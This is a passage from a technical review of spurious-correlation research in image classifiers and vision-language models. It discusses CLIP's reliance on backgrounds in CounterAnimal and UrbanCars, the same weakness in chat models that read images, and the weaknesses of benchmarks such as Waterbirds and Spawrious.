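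As an invented example, suppose CLIP represents each image and caption with only two numbers. The first number is positive for a sheep's shape and negative for a bear's, and the second is positive for grass and negative for snow. The caption "a photo of a sheep" is at (0.8, 0.6) because so many captioned sheep stood on grass, and "a photo of a bear" is at (−0.8, −0.6). An image of a bear on snow, at (−0.5, −0.87), has a similarity of 0.92 to the bear caption. An image of a bear on grass, at (−0.5, 0.87), has a similarity of 0.12 to the sheep caption and −0.12 to the bear caption, so CLIP would classify it as a sheep.

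### CounterAnimal

CLIP gained its reputation for robustness by losing much less accuracy than ImageNet-trained networks on variants of ImageNet, including sketches and other renditions of its classes. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) questions this evidence because researchers designed those tests around the cues that ImageNet networks learn, and CLIP may have learned different ones. It adds that CLIP's training data may have included some of the test pictures.

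They therefore built a test around CLIP's own mistakes, called CounterAnimal:

1. They collected the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each of many ImageNet animals from iNaturalist, a website where people share sightings of wildlife.
2. They removed photographs that were wrongly labelled, damaged or unclear, or in which the animal was too small or largely hidden.
3. They labelled the background of each remaining photograph by hand, for example as snow, grass, water or sky.
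4. They ran one CLIP model on the photographs and kept the animals for which its accuracy differed by more than 5% between backgrounds. The background with the highest accuracy became the "easy" group and the one with the lowest became the "hard" group.

The resulting dataset has 45 animal classes, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The CLIP model had to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet class names. It recognised 97.62% of the polar bears on snow but only 70.91% of those on grass. Its accuracy on vultures fell from 87.76% against the sky to 41.84% in trees.

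The easy background is not always the animal's usual one. Bighorn sheep live in rocky mountains, but their easy background was grass (37.89%) and their hard one was rock (22.92%).

The table compares CLIP models with two networks trained on ImageNet. ViT is a transformer, the letters after it give its size (B, L and bigG, from small to large), and the last number is the image patch width in pixels. LAION is a lightly filtered web collection, with versions of 400 million and 2 billion image-text pairs. DataComp-1B has about a billion pairs and is filtered much more strictly.

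| Network | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 80.9% | 63.3% | 17.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's collection | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |
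| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

Larger networks had smaller drops. Using five times as much LAION data changed the drop by only 0.9 points for the smaller network and 1.6 for the larger. Better data helped much more. Training ViT-L/14 on DataComp-1B instead of LAION-400M nearly halved its drop, from 17.6 points to 9.4. That comparison slightly favours DataComp, because the model that selected the animals had trained on LAION-400M. But the drop with DataComp-1B was still 6.6 points smaller than with LAION-2B, which has about twice as many pictures.

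Wang and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. They prove that if the background is prominent enough and correlates almost perfectly with the caption in training, a simplified, linear version of CLIP makes many mistakes on pictures where the background points to the wrong label. In an experiment, they continued training CLIP on pictures in which each of nine objects usually appeared on its own background colour. Training with CLIP's objective made the model no more robust than standard training did, even when the captions named the colour.

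### Are ImageNet networks really more robust?

Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet networks are more robust than CLIP to the spurious cues in CounterAnimal. But they kept an animal only if a CLIP model did worse on one of its backgrounds. If they had selected the animals with an ImageNet network instead, the ranking might have been reversed.

They reply that the selection was deliberate, because they wanted to find the cues that CLIP learns, and that earlier tests had been biased in the same way towards ImageNet networks. They also show that the chosen photographs were harder for CLIP models not used in the selection, and they exclude the selecting model's network and training data from their comparisons of scale. The selecting model dropped 30.2 points, while the same network dropped 24.2 points when trained on LAION-2B and 23.5 when trained on OpenAI's collection. Most of the effect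 therefore carries over to other CLIP models.

This is good evidence that CLIP models share a weakness, but it does not justify the ranking. ImageNet networks had another advantage because they had trained on labelled photographs of exactly these 1,000 classes. Even so, the hard photographs were harder for them as well, with drops of 7.7 to 20.3 points.

The ranking also depends on the prompts. A large CLIP model trained on DFN-5B, another strictly filtered collection, scored 92.2% on the easy photographs and 88.0% on the hard ones when tested with OpenAI's prompts instead of a single template. This 4.2-point drop is smaller than that of any ImageNet network in the comparison.

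### How many of the errors come from the background?

Photographs with different backgrounds can also differ in other ways. A flamingo against the sky is usually flying, while one in water is usually standing. In *Concept Regions Matter* (CVPR 2026), Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi therefore tried to identify which part of each picture had led CLIP to its answer.

Their method groups image patches with similar representations, so one group might cover the animal's body and another the water. It then blocks CLIP from using each group in turn and measures how much the image's similarity to the label falls. A group's importance is its share of the total fall. The researchers used a second program to outline the animal, and counted an error as background-driven if the important groups lay mainly outside the outline.

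The CLIP model tested on CounterAnimal mislabelled 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. The background drove only 6.23% of the errors in the easy group and 7.26% in the hard group, or about 2.0 errors per 100 easy photographs and 3.4 per 100 hard ones. Background-driven errors would then explain only about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference in error rate between the groups. Most errors in CounterAnimal were confusions between similar-looking classes, such as a jaguar labelled "cheetah".

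This probably undercounts the background's influence, because the researchers measured importance for the label CLIP chose, not for the correct one. Suppose snow normally raises the score for "polar bear". Without the snow, on grass, CLIP may choose "brown bear" because of the animal's shape. The method would attribute this error to the animal, although the change of background caused it.

Agarwal and colleagues also changed the background directly, using an image generator to put the objects from 50 photographs in each of 33 ImageNet classes into 20 settings, such as a beach or a kitchen. The same CLIP model's accuracy fell by 23.8 points on average, though part of the fall may come from the editing, because generators can alter the object too. The drop ranged from almost nothing in some classes to more than 50 points in others. The share of errors driven by the background rose to 15.6%.

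The object's size mattered even more. When the researchers shrank the objects, the share of background-driven errors roughly doubled for many of the 18 models they tested. For the best model, a large one trained on DFN-5B, that share rose from 15.9% to 30.4%, and accuracy fell from 65.2% to 39.3%. A small white bear in a wide green landscape is therefore harder to classify than the close-ups in CounterAnimal.

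Agarwal and colleagues also say that curated training data reduces reliance on the background, but their figures give this little support. For ViT-L/14, the share of background-driven errors on the new backgrounds was 15.7% with DataComp-1B, 16.9% with LAION-2B and 17.1% with OpenAI's collection. For the smaller ViT-B/32, the share was much higher with DataComp-1B (23.6%) than with OpenAI's collection (14.0%).

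### Two misleading cues at once

The broadest test so far casts doubt on CounterAnimal's findings about model size and amount of training data. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) evaluated 194 public CLIP-type models, with 63 million to 3.6 billion weights, on ImageNet, the CelebA portraits, and UrbanCars. The task in UrbanCars is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as pickups. Its two spurious cues are the city or country background and an object beside the car, such as a traffic light or a cow.

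The table shows how closely two properties of the models went with their accuracy, as a rank correlation from −1 to 1.

| | ImageNet, average | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Number of training pictures | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Models with more training data did better on the worst group of UrbanCars, but larger models did not. Among models that differed only in network size, the larger ones scored on average 2.6 points higher on ImageNet and 4.2 points lower on the worst group of UrbanCars. The drop on UrbanCars was inconsistent, as the larger model did better in 12 comparisons and the smaller in 13.

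High accuracy on ImageNet was also a poor predictor of worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. Three models with 83 to 85% accuracy on ImageNet scored 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% on the worst group of UrbanCars.

In both studies, models trained on carefully filtered data did better. Models trained on one filtered collection averaged 78.7% on the worst group of UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for those trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole gap to filtering, but the two averages cover different networks. Filtered data also did better in their comparisons within the same type of network.

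Both results on model size could be right, because the tests differ. CounterAnimal uses real photographs and averages over 45 animals, while UrbanCars uses composites and reports only accuracy on the worst of eight groups. In a two-class task, worst-group accuracy also falls if a model is biased towards one class name, whatever the background. A larger model may recognise animals better in unfamiliar places and still have this bias.

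### Spurious words in the prompt

Written class names give developers a new way to supply information missing from the training set. For example, they can add "a photo of a black sheep" to the prompts for sheep. Some methods add such descriptions automatically, by prompting a language model to describe an object's appearance or by searching a vocabulary for fitting words. They use the resulting attributes when adapting CLIP to a task with a few labelled photographs.

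Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Black Sheep in the Herd*, found that some of these attributes describe the object's surroundings. For "mountain bike", a language model listed wheels and a handle, but also trees and road. The researchers checked the attributes by hand, using heatmaps on five photographs per class, and removed those that were not part of the object.

They tested two existing methods on four datasets, covering aircraft, scenes, flowers and textures. Less than 7% of the attributes were spurious, yet removing them raised average accuracy on classes not used for adaptation from 65.30% to 67.66% for one method and from 66.07% to 67.69% for the other. Accuracy on the classes used for adaptation rose by less than half a percentage point. Asking the language model to focus on the object itself worked less well, reducing the share of spurious attributes only from 6.06% to 5.76%.

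Manual inspection is too slow for large collections, so Tian and colleagues automated it in a method called Spurious Attribute Probing:

1. A model that reads both images and text separates the attributes that belong to the object from those that do not.
2. A second classifier predicts the class from the attributes alone, which gives each attribute a weight.
3. The method marks an attribute as spurious if it does not belong to the object but has a large weight.

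For "fireboat", two of the three most heavily weighted attributes were sea and lake. The second step matters because an attribute may appear beside an object by chance without affecting the classifier.

Removing a word does not stop the image network from using the cue. A companion method, Spurious Attribute Shielding, therefore turns each spurious attribute into an extra class during training. If streetlights are a cue for "vehicle", the model also has to tell vehicles from streetlights, so a streetlight alone is no longer evidence for "vehicle". Networks trained on the larger version of ImageNet, where "bird feeder" is a separate class, have a similar advantage.

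Despite the paper's title, neither method would help a model recognize a black sheep, because the first step keeps any attribute that belongs to the animal, including white fur.

### Choosing the prompt for each photograph

SAGE, Ye and colleagues' method, needs neither training nor a list of spurious cues. It starts with 80 prompt templates, such as "a photo of a …". For each photograph and template, it calculates the difference between the highest and lowest similarity to any class, then classifies the photograph with the template that gives the largest difference. The idea is that a prompt affected by a spurious cue gives the classes similar scores.

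SAGE raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 36.7% to 44.9%, averaged over five models. A randomly chosen template scored 40.1%, so SAGE's selection rule accounted for 4.8 points of the gain. Accuracy fell for one model, ALIGN, from 50.0% to 47.0%. On CelebA, the average rose from 75.3% to 80.6%.

The rule can also favour the wrong prompt. A large difference means that CLIP separates the classes clearly, but it may be using the background to do so. In the invented example, a template that put more weight on grass would widen the gap for a bear on grass and make CLIP more confident in the wrong answer, "sheep".

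A worst-group accuracy of 44.9% is below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes, and far below the 90% or more that last-layer retraining reaches with labelled photographs. The class names may be partly responsible, because "waterbird" contains the name of the spurious background. Sarridis and colleagues avoided this in UrbanCars by using names such as "sedan" and "pickup" instead of "urban" and "country".

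### Chat models that read images

Chat models that accept pictures usually pass them through an image network, often one from CLIP, and feed its output to a language model. Wang and colleagues tested two early ones, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5, on CounterAnimal with 20 easily confused names per animal. MiniGPT-4's accuracy fell from 48.0% on easy photographs to 39.7% on hard ones, and LLaVA-1.5's fell from 40.1% to 30.1%. OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 dropped more on the same task, by 14.3 points, but it started from 86.4%. As a share of their accuracy on easy photographs, MiniGPT-4 and CLIP both lost about 17%, and LLaVA-1.5 lost 25%.

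A chat model can make two kinds of mistake when an object and its usual setting come apart. It may miss an object in an unusual place, or report one that is absent because its usual surroundings are there. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, measured both:

1. GPT-4 suggested up to 32 things that often appear with an object, such as a road with a fire hydrant.
2. A detection program ranked real photographs by how clearly each of these cues was present.
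3. The chat model answered three differently worded yes-or-no questions about whether the object was in the picture.
4. The researchers compared its answers on the photographs at the top and bottom of each ranking, and reported the cue with the largest effect.

The table gives results on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. The first two numeric columns show how often the model found an object that was there, and the last two show how often it reported one that was not.

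| Model | Found, cue present | Found, cue absent | Imagined, cue present | Imagined, cue absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |
| Llama-3.2, 11B (2024) | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6, 7B (2024) | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| Qwen2-VL, 7B (2024) | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5, 9B (2026) | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |

All five models made both kinds of mistake. One of LLaVA's strongest cues was a feeder, which led it to report birds that were not there, much as ImageNet classifiers label pictures of empty feeders as hummingbirds.

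On COCO, Qwen3.5 had the smallest gap between its rates of reporting absent objects with and without the cue, but this was not true on 100 ImageNet classes. There it reported absent objects in 18.8% of photographs with the cue and 1.9% of those without, compared with 12.1% and 0.5% for the older Qwen2-VL. Hosseini and colleagues warn against using their figures to rank the models. The figures are also for the worst cue for each object, so they overstate the effect of a typical one.

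Instructions in the prompt did not solve the problem. When the researchers told three of the 2024 models to focus on key details and ignore misleading backgrounds, all three more often reported objects that were absent from photographs with the cue. The rate for LLaVA-1.6 rose from 12.5% to 24.6%. Giving Llama-3.2 a list of likely cues reduced its rate from 11.0% to 4.8%, but it then detected only 73.3% of the objects that were present with their usual cue, down from 95.1%.

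Part of the problem comes from the image network. A simple classifier trained on its representations, without a language model, had a gap of about 6 points between photographs with and without the cue, similar to Qwen2-VL's gap.

*MM-SpuBench* (2024) covers more kinds of cue. Its 2,400 multiple-choice questions are about pictures that a CLIP model had misclassified, and the wrong options are based on the misleading cues. GPT-4V scored 80.9%, Claude 3 Opus 77.2% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 58.1%, compared with 25% for guessing. GPT-4V also wrote the questions, which may have helped it. It scored 83.6% when the misleading cue was the background but 72.7% when it was colour, as with a green banana. All six commercial models did worse on colour than on background, so a black sheep might be harder for them than a sheep on a beach. The test has no matching questions without misleading cues, so some of these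 errors may reflect difficult pictures.

Later work found similar effects. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) reports that a scene helps models identify objects that fit it, even when noise obscures those objects, and distracts models from objects that do not fit. *ORIC* (2025) includes a picture of an office in which GPT-5, a 2025 model, reported the expected computer mouse but missed a train. This single example gives no error rate. Qwen3.5, a small open model, is the only 2026 model with a measured error rate here, and its results do not show how often the largest models of late 2026 make the same mistakes.

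## How far can the reported improvements be trusted?

Many methods score between 90% and 93% on the worst group of Waterbirds, compared with 60.0% for standard training in the original experiment. But Idrissi and colleagues showed that careful tuning of standard training closes most of that gap.

### What a Waterbirds score measures

Much of the reported accuracy comes from pretraining on ImageNet, which includes many of the same kinds of bird. When Chew and Wang trained a smaller network from scratch, even Group DRO correctly classified only 76.7% of the birds on mismatched backgrounds.

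Waterbirds are the rarer class, so a method can improve its score by balancing waterbirds and landbirds, without reducing the classifier's reliance on the background. *Spawrious* cites results from Idrissi and colleagues to argue that such balancing removes most of the difficulty.

The rarest group, waterbirds on land, has only 56 images in the training set and 133 in the validation set. If a network classifies 90% of such birds correctly, its accuracy measured on 133 images will usually be within about 5 points of that. This margin is too wide to choose between settings that differ by a point or two, and the leading methods differ by about that much.

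Every picture is a composite, and the background is the only labelled cue. A network could stop using the water and rely more on some other cue, and a test that groups the birds only by background might not reveal the change.

### Dogs in six places

Spawrious controls the link between class and background by generating every picture. It fills in a text template with one of four dog breeds, one of six places, a pose, a fur colour and a time of day, and passes the result to the image generator Stable Diffusion. It then uses a second program to caption each picture, and discards those whose captions lack important words such as "dog". The breeds are equally common, so balancing the classes has no effect.

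In the one-to-one versions, each breed has its own background in 97% of the pictures from one training environment and 87% of those from the other. The remaining pictures use a background that all four breeds share. At test time, each breed appears on a different background from the one it had in training. In all but one case, that background belonged to another breed in training.

The many-to-many versions link pairs of breeds to pairs of backgrounds, with no exceptions. In the hardest one, bulldogs and dachshunds are always on a beach or in snow, while labradors and corgis are always on a mountain or in a desert. The background rules out two breeds but cannot distinguish the other two, so the network has to learn something about the dogs. It can still fail when the test swaps the two pairs' backgrounds.

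The table shows average accuracy over six versions, three of each type. CORAL, CausIRL and MMD-AAE train the network to produce similar representations across training environments.

| Method | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | Hardest many-to-many version, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 63.1% | 70.2% | 58.7% |
| Group DRO | 63.5% | 72.6% | 60.9% |
| IRM | 60.6% | 71.9% | 60.9% |
| CORAL | 70.8% | 77.5% | 68.0% |
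| CausIRL | 70.5% | 77.2% | 68.9% |
| MMD-AAE | 71.9% | 70.2% | 54.4% |

All six methods scored 98 to 99% on new pictures with the training backgrounds. CORAL's lead of about 7 points over standard training supports the complaint that DomainBed contained too few spurious correlations to separate the methods. But MMD-AAE came first with the smaller network and did no better than standard training with the larger one, so a ranking from one network may not hold for another. The makers also graded the versions as easy, medium or hard by how well standard training did on them, which somewhat disadvantages standard training on the hard ones.

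### Removing one cue can strengthen another

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when a training set has two spurious cues. They built UrbanCars, a set of pictures of city and country cars. The background and the object beside the car each match the type of car in 95% of the training pictures. The two cues are independent, so both are mismatched in only 0.25% of those pictures.

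The table shows accuracy on the training mix and how many points it falls when one or both cues mislead. JTT, which adds extra copies of the pictures that a first network gets wrong, appears twice because its results depended on how long that first network trained.

| Method | Cue labels in training | Training mix | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
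| Group DRO | Background | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO | Both | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| JTT, one pass | None | 95.9% | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 |
| JTT, two passes | None | 94.6% | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | None | 96.7% | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

With labels for the background alone, Group DRO made the network much less dependent on the background but more than twice as dependent on the object. This is to be expected, because the object still predicts the type of car 95% of the time. A developer who balanced grass across the sheep and bears but never recorded fur colour would similarly risk making the classifier more dependent on fur colour.

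JTT's results flipped because its first network learns the two cues at different times. After one pass through the data, the network's answers matched the background in 82.6% of the validation pictures and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. The network's mistakes are therefore mostly on pictures with a misleading background after one pass, but include more pictures with a misleading object after two.

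Li and colleagues also found an unplanned cue in ImageNet. Many of its training photos of cartons have a faint watermark in Chinese characters, giving the name of a carton factory or a contact person. None of the validation photos of cartons has one. When they added a similar watermark to every validation photo, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and the average probability it assigned to "carton" rose by 7.6 points. CLIP's overall accuracy fell by only 4 to 5 points, but its accuracy on cartons rose by 12 to 16 points. Its training data may explain this, since the web collection LAION also contains watermarked cartons.

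On ImageNet, the evidence that reducing one cue strengthens another is weaker. Retraining the last layer on pictures with altered textures raised the watermark's effect on carton accuracy from 30 points to 36. But ImageNet has only 50 validation photographs of cartons, so the six-point increase amounts to three photographs. The total loss from the watermark hardly changed (25.9 points compared with 25.4).

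The researchers' own method, Last Layer Ensemble, did best when both cues were misleading. It alters the training pictures in a different way for each cue, for example by swapping backgrounds or adding watermarks, and trains a separate last layer on each version. Another small classifier sets the weight of each layer for each new picture. The method needs no cue labels on individual pictures, but the developer has to know every type of cue in advance.

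### Training on many cues at once

Later work has reduced the problem but not removed it. Some of the image-and-text models that Sarridis and colleagues tested did well on the worst-performing group of UrbanCars, but these models had not been trained on its skewed images. Their scores therefore do not show that a training method can keep a model from relying on two spurious cues at once.

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) is a more direct attempt. The researchers collected cues from real mistakes, starting with 11,225 picture questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and then human annotators picked out the mistakes that a spurious cue seemed to explain, such as calling the weather rainy because someone in the sunshine holds an umbrella. The researchers then generated pictures with and without each cue, and kept the 124 cues that lowered the score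 of at least one of three chat models by at least 30 points.

The researchers tested 15 chat models released in 2025 or earlier. The best answered 35.0% of the original questions correctly, below the 40.7% expected from guessing. The same models scored 68 to 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources. The researchers had chosen the original questions to elicit failures, so the low scores are not an estimate of how often chat models make such mistakes in normal use.

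Further training on generated pictures of some cues improved accuracy on others. A small Qwen2.5 model's accuracy rose from 35.2% to 78.4% on cues it had not trained on, but fell from 81.2% to 67.2% on ordinary questions. With ordinary questions added to the training, the model scored 64.8% on the untrained cues and 74.5% on ordinary questions.

The researchers suggest that models need shortcuts for their ordinary performance. Another possible explanation is that the model learned to avoid whatever answer the scene suggests, because that answer is always wrong in the training pictures. This would also raise the first score and lower the second.

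### Benchmarks that disagree

*Change is Hard* (Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical data, using over 10,000 trained models. The methods helped with some kinds of shift but not others, and improving worst-group accuracy could worsen results on other measures.

*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) re-examined those results and found that the methods ranked differently across datasets. Last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++, a collection of objects in varied settings. In the paper's own runs, however, the best method on Waterbirds was LISA, which trains on blends of two pictures.

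They propose three conditions for a useful benchmark. Standard training should do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and the benchmark should agree most with others whose difficulty comes from spurious cues to a similar degree. They measure that degree as

K = log [ P(correct labels | reweighted network) / P(correct labels | standard network) ],

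where both probabilities refer to the test pictures in the worst group. A high K means that training against the cue helps a great deal, so the cue is a main source of difficulty. K was 2.39 for the CelebA portraits, 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++. A gain on NICO++ is therefore poor evidence that a method removes spurious cues.

Waterbirds did well on all three conditions. Its top score for agreement may be partly due to Citybirds, a copy of it with urban and rural backgrounds that Bell and colleagues made themselves. ImageNetBG, a version of ImageNet-9, met none of the conditions. After standard training, the standard deviation of accuracy across its groups was only 0.65 points, so it had no clear worst group to improve.

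Their advice is to calculate K for one's own data and use the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest K. Compared with using Group DRO, this rule raised worst-group accuracy from 58.7% to 59.3% on Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs from around the world, but lowered it from 75.9% to 72.3% on MetaShift.

### When keeping the cue scores higher

A test can favour the spurious cue even if its pictures come from a new place. If 93% of the sheep in another country are white and 93% of the bears are dark, the fur rule from the invented flock is right 93% of the time. It still scores higher than a shape rule that is right 90% of the time, although the fur rule gets every dark sheep wrong.

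DomainBed's version of the coloured digits has this flaw. Colour is a more reliable cue than shape in two of the three environments, so in those two tests a network that followed colour would beat one that used shape perfectly.

Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy diverge when the cue helps on most pictures and the exceptions are rare. Several studies had reported a nearly linear relation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) found that the relation is nonlinear when the mix of groups shifts. A developer therefore cannot assume that a better average brings a proportionate gain on the exceptions.

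A small accuracy gap between groups can also hide low accuracy. With labels for both cues in UrbanCars, subsampling lost 6.3 points when both cues were misleading, while Group DRO lost 16.4. But subsampling started from an accuracy of 71.1%, so it classified 64.8% of those pictures correctly, compared with 75.2% for Group DRO.

### Two validation photographs

The standard benchmarks usually provide plenty of minority-group pictures for choosing settings. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) removed most of these pictures from four of their five datasets. They used 800 training and 200 validation pictures for each of the four, and each minority group made up 1%, or 8 training and 2 validation pictures. They made two versions of each of these datasets, one with two minority groups and one with a single group.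 The fifth dataset, a set of ovarian follicle images, kept its natural proportions.

They trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch and then tried to correct them with Group DRO, last-layer retraining and three methods based on explanations of the network's decisions:

- P-ClArC finds the direction in the representation that corresponds to the cue and removes it.
- RR-ClArC penalises the network for responding to changes along that direction.
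- CFKD alters pictures with an image generator until the network changes its answer. A teacher checks whether the true class changed. If it did not, the altered picture joins the training set with its old label.

The table averages their published results over all nine dataset versions, using the true cue labels where a method needs them.

| Method | Mean of the four groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
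| No correction | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% |

CFKD had the highest group mean in six of the nine cases, but it failed on one version of a breast cancer dataset, where the group mean stayed at 75.4% and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Unlike the other methods, it also had help from a teacher, a network trained on balanced data that stood in for a human expert. Both researchers who ran the comparison work on CFKD, so a comparison by another team would be stronger evidence.

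Delzer and Bender tested the two older methods under unfavourable conditions. Last-layer retraining normally uses new photographs, but they reused training pictures, most of which the network already labelled correctly. They also applied Group DRO to networks that had already learned the shortcut, instead of using it from the start. Their results show how these methods perform with very little data and do not overturn the earlier results.

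The finding about validation sets applies to any method with settings to choose. If a validation set has only two photographs from a group, the measured accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A classifier that is right about 40% of the exceptions has a 16% chance of getting both right. If a developer tries 20 such classifiers and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one looks perfect is 97%. A much better classifier, right 80% of the time, has a 36% chance of getting at least one wrong, and the developer may discard it.

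On pictures of coloured squares, the researchers ran RR-ClArC once with the true cue labels and once with labels from clustered heatmaps. The two sets of labels were nearly identical, yet the group mean was 79.6% with the true labels and 86.8% with the heatmap labels. Results varied most for methods with many settings to tune, while Group DRO, which has few, gave steadier results.

### What a sound test needs

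A sound test needs enough photographs in every group. To tell a 90% accurate classifier from a 93% accurate one, a tester needs about 660 photographs per group if each classifier gets its own sample. Fewer will do if both label the same photographs, because they will mislabel many of the same ones. Results also vary between training runs, so each method needs several runs.

The test should cover every combination of two or more cues. For sheep and bears with white or dark fur, on grass or ice, that means eight groups and about 5,300 photographs. The photographs should be unedited, and each cue should point to the right label as often as to the wrong one, so that a network gains nothing by following the cue or going against it.

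Researchers should fix all settings before they look at the test results, tune standard training as thoroughly as the new method, and count the cue labels in the validation set as part of the labeling the method requires. They should report accuracy for each group and for the mix of animals they expect in use.

Even then, the test covers only the cues its makers recorded. Delzer and Bender were looking for a colour difference between two hospitals when they found black bars across a few of the tissue images in their cancer dataset. In the sample they used, the bars appeared only on healthy tissue.
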